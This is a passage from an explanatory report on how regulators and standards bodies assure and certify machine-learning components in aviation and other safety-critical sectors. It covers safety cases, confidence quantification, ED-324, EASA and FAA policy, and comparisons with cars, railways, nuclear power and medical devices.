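Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that 40% of the risks in the safety case were still open or not properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The personnel and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. The review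 found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave called many military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Wilkinson's *Review of "The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation"* quotes Nancy Leveson's statement that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. This comparison with aviation is weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil and flying airliners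 involve different dangers.

Defenders reply that the fault lies in how people write safety cases. Haddon-Cave himself calls them "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a process in which developers look for ways the system may be unsafe. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, now includes the Nimrod failings in its guide for inspectors.

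A contributor to the System Safety mailing list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, sees no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. The contributor says some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to assessors who require a safety case. This is a fair point about assessors, but it does not fully answer the concern about developers. The writer of a safety case has more freedom to choose evidence than a developer working from a fixed list, who must collect certain evidence even if it might be unwelcome.

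### Putting a number on confidence

If assessors could calculate how much confidence a case deserves, they could compare it with a required level. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the camera function's four sub-claims, and the doubts are independent. Multiplying gives 81% confidence in the main claim. But a real case may have hundreds of sub-claims, and 100 of them at 95% would give 0.6%, however good the argument.

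Averaging avoids this collapse but can hide a serious weakness. If the assessor is 95% sure of each of three sub-claims but only 10% sure of a fourth, that encounters in service will be like those tested, the average is still 74%.

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed techniques, most of them more sophisticated than these, and found implausible results for nine. In one example with 21 hazards, they replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that strongly undermined it, and the calculated support for the safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then counted 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the support fell to 0.08.

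With another technique, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%. A third technique used a questionnaire to rate a hazard log, the record of known hazards. Two engineers with a long history of incompetence could earn the top rating if they worked independently, attended the right meetings and their incompetence was documented.

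In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend multiplication for general use, though they had proposed it themselves. The formula in their new method depends on why an argument has several sub-claims, which may, for example, cover different situations or independently support the same conclusion. Assessors calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound, so an assessor who thought the list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete would reject the case without calculating anything.

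This answers the most extreme examples well. But the result then depends on the assessors' earlier judgement that each sub-claim is true, and the calculation cannot show whether that judgement was right. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves treat the numbers as a supplement, useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering.

### Telling a strong case from a weak one

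Assessors' judgement is largely untested. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students rated steps in an argument on a five-point scale. When they rated the same steps again, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of step. In a separate survey of 21 safety experts who had only watched a presentation about a proposed technique, 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral. Neither study measured whether reviewers can recognise a bad argument.

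Researchers could measure this by planting known flaws in otherwise sound cases and counting how many the reviewers find. An authority needs a result of the form

P(a case passes review, given that it has a serious flaw) ≤ α

Suppose ten in every 100 assurance cases have a serious flaw, and reviewers accept all the sound ones. If they catch six of the flawed cases, about 4% of the cases they accept are still flawed. If they catch nine, about 1% are. A rough estimate of the share reviewers catch would not need a large experiment. If they found all of 29 planted flaws, that would show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten flaws of that kind.

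The same experiment could test AI reviewers on thousands of cases. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes using language models as reviewers because human reviewers may struggle to extract the argument from the documents and comment mainly on presentation instead. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) found that existing tools of this kind had limited coverage and relied on human judgement. Models have improved greatly since then, so they are worth testing again.

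The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones. It is easy to insert a contradiction or delete a test report, but much harder to reproduce a danger that the writers never thought of. For example, a reviewer may find nothing wrong in the text of a claim that encounters in service will be like those tested, and would need to know about snow to see the problem.

Researchers would therefore also have to compare assessments with what happened later. Graydon and Holloway propose checking whether systems whose cases earned more confidence went on to have fewer accidents and incidents. In *Safety Cases*, Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins, who support the approach, also call for evidence of whether safety cases work and in what circumstances. Such a study would take years because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

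## What regulators and standards accept so far

Manufacturers are already asking authorities to approve learned components, but comparing assurance cases with later accidents would take years. As of December 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA recognises a published standard for assuring these components. An authority can also agree a method with a single applicant, as the FAA did for a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, so it is too strong to say that authorities accept no method. There is still no recognised standard or publicly known precedent for aircraft functions whose failure could kill people.

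### Six concerns from 2021

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), examined whether existing aviation standards suit the way developers build learned components, and outlined what a new standard would need. Bezzecchi and colleagues list its main concerns:

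- Existing standards do not cover specifications made of data, or the uncertainty that comes with them.
- Engineers lose the usual written requirements, traceability and explicit design.
- Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour.
- Ordinary verification and validation are poor at predicting or detecting that behaviour.
- Designers and users may be unable to interpret or justify what the component does.
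- Conventional systems that use the component's output must cope with its uncertainty.

The last concern arises, for example, when an autopilot designed to receive another aircraft's position instead receives a report that an aircraft is 70% likely to be there. The autopilot cannot act on that report until somebody decides how high the probability must be for it to turn. A lower threshold means fewer missed aircraft but more false alarms.

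The FAA and EASA both endorsed these concerns, so regulators and industry have largely agreed on the problem for five years. They disagree mostly about what evidence would solve it.

### A standard for the machine learning constituent

The committee then started on a standard, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. It adds a layer between the standards for aircraft systems and those for software and hardware, without changing either. The new layer covers the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines this as one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run.

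For the camera function, the constituent would include the network, the code that resizes each image beforehand, and the code that turns the network's raw output into a position. It could extend over several pieces of software and hardware or form part of a single program. Under the draft, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers carry out the usual hazard assessment. If the function needs level A or B, they cannot use the standard.
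2. They write requirements for what the constituent must do and how well, and validate them.
3. They set quality criteria for the data, then collect the data and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
4. They train the model and verify it against the requirements.
5. Software and hardware teams implement the model under the existing standards, such as DO-178C.
6. Engineers check that the implemented model still performs like the trained one.

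This is the W-shaped process that EASA also uses. The final check is necessary because parts that are each correct alone can still fail together. Suppose one program prepares the images and a graphics chip runs the network. If the program sends the colours in the order red, green, blue and the chip reads them as blue, green, red, both can pass their own tests, but the network receives images unlike any in its training data. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can verify the match only after putting the parts together.

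Learning assurance is the confidence this process is meant to provide. EASA's definition starts like that of development assurance, with planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors. It also requires the component to reach a specified level of performance and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as "sufficient". Werner and colleagues point out that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

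The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. A network that misses one aircraft in 1,000 is correct if its requirement allows that many misses. This lets the network fit into existing standards, but any assurance of its safety then depends on the requirement and on the test data used to show that the network meets it.

The first edition covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and nothing above level C or its equivalents in air traffic management. It leaves security and human factors to other documents. The committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. Limiting a new method to level C is a sensible precaution, but it excludes the functions that need the method most. The permitted probability of a level C failure is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which is 10,000 times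 the limit for a catastrophic one.

### Waiting for publication

The committee has repeatedly postponed the standard:

| When the committee gave the target | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Before July 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| August 2025 | June 2026 |
| June 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| December 2026 | 31 December 2026 |

The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August. In EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the committee reported strong agreement on the technical content. But the committee's web page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft in December 2026. Worked examples and supporting information are due in June 2027.

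After ED-324 is published, regulators must still recognise it before it becomes an accepted means of compliance. RTCA published DO-178C in December 2011, but the FAA did not recognise it until July 2013. EASA may recognise ED-324 faster, since it has already cited the draft in a rule proposal.

### EASA's objectives

EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 as a concept paper, which has no legal force. It made the guidance binding on individual projects through a special condition, an extra requirement for a product with a new feature that the rules do not cover. The special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), followed proposals from applicants to put neural networks in their systems. It adds to the existing requirements for small aeroplanes, which EASA considered inadequate on explainability and ethics. The applicant must show compliance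 with every applicable objective in the concept paper. EASA supplies no associated means of compliance, so the applicant must also propose how to show it.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025), EASA will at first accept only constituents trained offline by supervised learning, and none at level A or B. Developers cannot claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA described assistance to aircrew as still being explored and mentioned no approved product. This is only weak evidence that no approval had come, because the paper was about policy.

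EASA is turning the objectives into rules. In November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, to bring the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist or work with people, as well as unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it would limit the criticality of AI systems at first and forbid them to keep learning in service. Developers could still retrain a model offline and release it through a controlled process.

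The proposal is not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that consultation had closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits than EASA. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and that "black box" systems nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety systems. EASA, by contrast, allows extra safety measures where developers cannot fully explain a model. Taken literally, the association's position would rule out the camera function even if it only gave advice.

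### Reinforcement learning and advanced automation

In June 2026 EASA released another concept paper for comment. It covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI such as expert systems, and "advanced automation", in which EASA says the human user may be remote or absent.

A program trained by reinforcement learning tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its weights to increase a numerical reward. An assessor has no labelled dataset to inspect, and the program's own choices affect which situations it meets. If a collision-avoidance program learns early to turn left, its training may include few examples of what happens after a right turn. Learning assurance would therefore have to cover the simulator and the reward as well as the data. The committee behind ED-324 plans to publish an analysis of these gaps in mid-2027.

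*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two alternatives in the concept paper to continuous human monitoring. A remote supervisor could step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" could take over the supervisor's job. The first option depends on the system detecting its own problems and on the person reacting in time. The second is a runtime monitor, so it needs evidence that it doesn't fail in the same situations as the system it monitors.

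The same blog post describes a "net safety benefit", which would reduce the required assurance level by one step if AI made an operation safer overall. EASA would not allow the reduction for the most catastrophic failures, or let the level fall below a set minimum. Certification has traditionally given no credit for accidents a system prevents, and the proposal would correct that. But to show the benefit, an applicant would have to predict how well the system will perform in service, and the lower assurance level would then require less evidence that the system works.

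"Shadow operations" could supply some of that evidence. A system would run on real flights without anyone acting on its output, so developers could count the camera function's misses at no risk. They would learn less about a planner, because the aircraft would follow the pilot's route and never reach the situations the planner's route would have led to.

EASA also suggests that an AI engineering tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. On that principle, an applicant could use an AI system to write a proof about the altitude limiter's code, as long as a trusted checker verified it. Engineers would still have to confirm that the proof was about the right requirement.

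### The FAA and the cruise-level network

The FAA prefers to start with real applications and write general rules later. It uses issue papers, each recording a certification question that arises in a project and the answer the FAA and the applicant agree on.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used this process for its Recommended Cruise Level function. The function suggests the best altitude to a pilot, who can ignore it, so it needed only level D. Collins replaced a computationally demanding algorithm with a small neural network. It then gave the FAA a white paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. After more than a year of work, the FAA approved an issue paper on how such a network can comply with several of its equipment standards.

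*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), an account of an industry panel, reports Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the company's aim was to test the certification path. This makes the function a good first case but a weak precedent for harder ones. A conventional algorithm already did the job, so Collins had a source of right answers for any combination of inputs, whereas no such source exists for the camera function.

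Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to ED-324's emphasis on the development process over the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of each model, then show that the deployed system meets them:

| Characteristic | What the applicant must establish |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the development data |
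| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain |
| Expected error | How large the error will be when the model makes predictions |
| Confidence | How good the output is, as a statistical assessment |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

The objection has merit because two developers could train networks by the same process on the same images, but with different random starting weights, and one network might miss more aircraft over snow than the other. Their process records would look the same, so only a test of the finished networks could reveal the difference.

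But the tests can do this only if they include snow, and the process governs which images testers collect. The FAA's list also has a gap, because it describes unintended behaviour as what a model does outside its operational design domain. That covers the traffic cone that a network mistook for a helicopter, provided that cones lie outside the domain, but not the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, which could take the same shortcut on every image inside its domain.

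The FAA accepts a process-based standard, DO-178C, for ordinary software but distrusts one for neural networks. The difference is reasonable because the FAA trusts DO-178C mainly for the safety record of software developed under it, and neural networks have no such record yet.

The FAA has research on higher levels but no policy for them. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), by GE researchers working for the FAA, applies the Overarching Properties to a level A system that helps line up an aircraft with the runway. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such technology with confidence. At the end of September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy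 Open for Comment* listed no draft policies on any subject.

An issue paper resolves a question for its applicant but gives other companies little to plan around. A bill published by the Office of Rep. Nehls (2026) would require the FAA to plan how to set stable policy on subjects that often appear in issue papers. Manufacturers that sell in both the US and Europe may also have to prepare separate evidence for the FAA and EASA. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that leaders of the two agencies will regularly review certification routes and flight deck automation.

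### The case for keeping existing processes

Ford told the panel he saw no need to "reinvent assurance". He argued that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology they used to build it. Collins freezes its networks before installation, so they are deterministic. Jon Damush of the avionics company uAvionix added that the regulations already allow applicants to show safety "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator", the head of the FAA.

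They are right about the law and about hazard assessment, which works the same way for any technology. Their argument largely holds at level D, because Dmitriev and colleagues found that a frozen network could meet every applicable objective of DO-178C without changes to the standard.

Above level D, freezing the network does not solve the main problem. A frozen network that misses a dark aircraft over snow will miss it every time, but engineers still have to discover the failure. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi developer Joby Aviation told the same panel that developers must prove their training data fully represent the operating conditions, which he considered hard but manageable "with rigor and documentation". EASA's MLEAP project spent two years studying how to prove this and found no objective method. The panellists work for companies that want such systems approved, which gives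 them both practical experience and an interest in the answer.

### How other sectors compare

Other industries accept more than aviation in some cases and less in others:

| Sector | What authorities accept | Criticality | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, United States | A frozen network that recommends cruising altitudes | Level D | Design, data and test results agreed in an issue paper |
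| Aviation, Europe | Applications under special conditions | No higher than level C at first | The applicant's own way of meeting EASA's objectives |
| Cars under UN rules | Automated lane keeping on motorways | Control of the car while the driver looks away | Audit, track tests and road tests |
| Industrial machinery | No general method for a learned safety function | Depends on the case | An argument from first principles |
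| Railways | Driverless metros without machine learning | High | Conventional safety standards and a controlled track |
| Nuclear power | Shared principles, but no general method | Depends on the case | A safety case for the particular use |
| Medical devices, United States | Many programs that read images or signals | Mostly moderate risk | Clinical performance or comparison with an earlier device |

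### Cars

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with inadequate functions. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, manage data through a separate life cycle, and assemble the results into an assurance argument. They must also monitor the component after release. Unlike ED-324, the document has no ceiling on integrity level, but it also sets no general limit on the error rate. Manufacturers use it voluntarily. A PAS is provisional, and ISO must review it after three years.

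UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 and legally binding in the countries that apply it, allows a car to keep itself in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. It originally allowed this at up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Germany's vehicle authority approved a Mercedes-Benz system under the regulation in December 2021.

The regulation contains a rare example of a written minimum for good driving. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

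time to collision > v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The car uses 3.5 m of this before it brakes and 8.3 m while braking at 6 m/s². This is the same physics as in the example of the stopped lorry, with a short delay added.

The formula in Regulation 157 assumes that the car can detect the other vehicle. The rule applies only if that vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the formula doesn't help an assessor judge whether a trained network will detect that movement. Auditors examine the manufacturer's safety concept and watch the car on a track and on the road, but the regulation has no specific method for assuring the network.

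A broader UN regulation on automated driving would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reports from service. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. If adopted then, it could not take effect before the end of the year, because countries have six months to object.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal authority approves a driverless system before it goes on the road. Waymo runs its robotaxis under state rules and permits, and they have covered 271 million miles without a driver. A company can therefore deploy a learned system widely without an accepted certification method.

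### Machinery, railways and nuclear power

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This advice covers only that technique, but the standard offers little other guidance to developers of learned safety functions. A new edition was still in progress in 2025.

A separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. For Class I, engineers can use existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and methods to achieve them. For Class III, engineers cannot identify such properties and methods. A small formula fitted to data might belong in Class I. The camera function would be in Class II only if engineers could find methods good enough to show that it generalises.

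The report also separates AI that performs a safety function from AI that other equipment prevents from affecting safety. The second kind is much easier to approve. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements, but it was still a draft in 2025.

In 2024, the IET guide found "no generally agreed norms" for good safety practice with AI. It explains that British authorities accept an argument from first principles where no suitable standard exists, and recommends caution when consequences are severe and uncertainty is large. A manufacturer can therefore seek approval without a standard, but must build the whole argument from first principles.

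The German research project safe.trAIn, which ended in 2024, developed a safety argument for driverless regional trains that use learned components to detect obstacles. Unlike driverless metros, these trains encounter level crossings, animals and people on the line, so their engineers face much the same problem as the engineers of the camera function.

The nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles for AI in September 2024. They advise developers to consider what happens if the AI fails and to design the rest of the plant to tolerate that failure. This follows established nuclear practice, in which separate protection systems limit the harm from any one fault. Developers can use this approach to put AI in less important roles, but it does not provide a way to show that a learned protection system is reliable.

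### Medical devices

The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices. One of the most autonomous is IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The FDA authorised it in 2018 to give a result without a specialist looking at the photographs.

In the trial, which Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published that year, the program found 173 (87.4%) of the 198 patients who had more than mild damage. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others. In advance, the researchers had set targets of 85% for the first rate and 82.5% for the second.

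A network that missed one aircraft in eight would be unacceptable as the only protection against a collision. The eye program is acceptable because the damage usually develops slowly, patients who test negative should return for another test within a year, and many would otherwise not be tested. Specialists can also establish the right answer for each patient, and a few hundred patients are enough to measure an error rate of around one in eight.

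Most AI devices reach the US market by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA can accept evidence of equivalence without a new clinical trial. But two programs with the same purpose and similar test scores can fail on different patients, so the earlier device's performance in hospitals is only indirect evidence about the new one.
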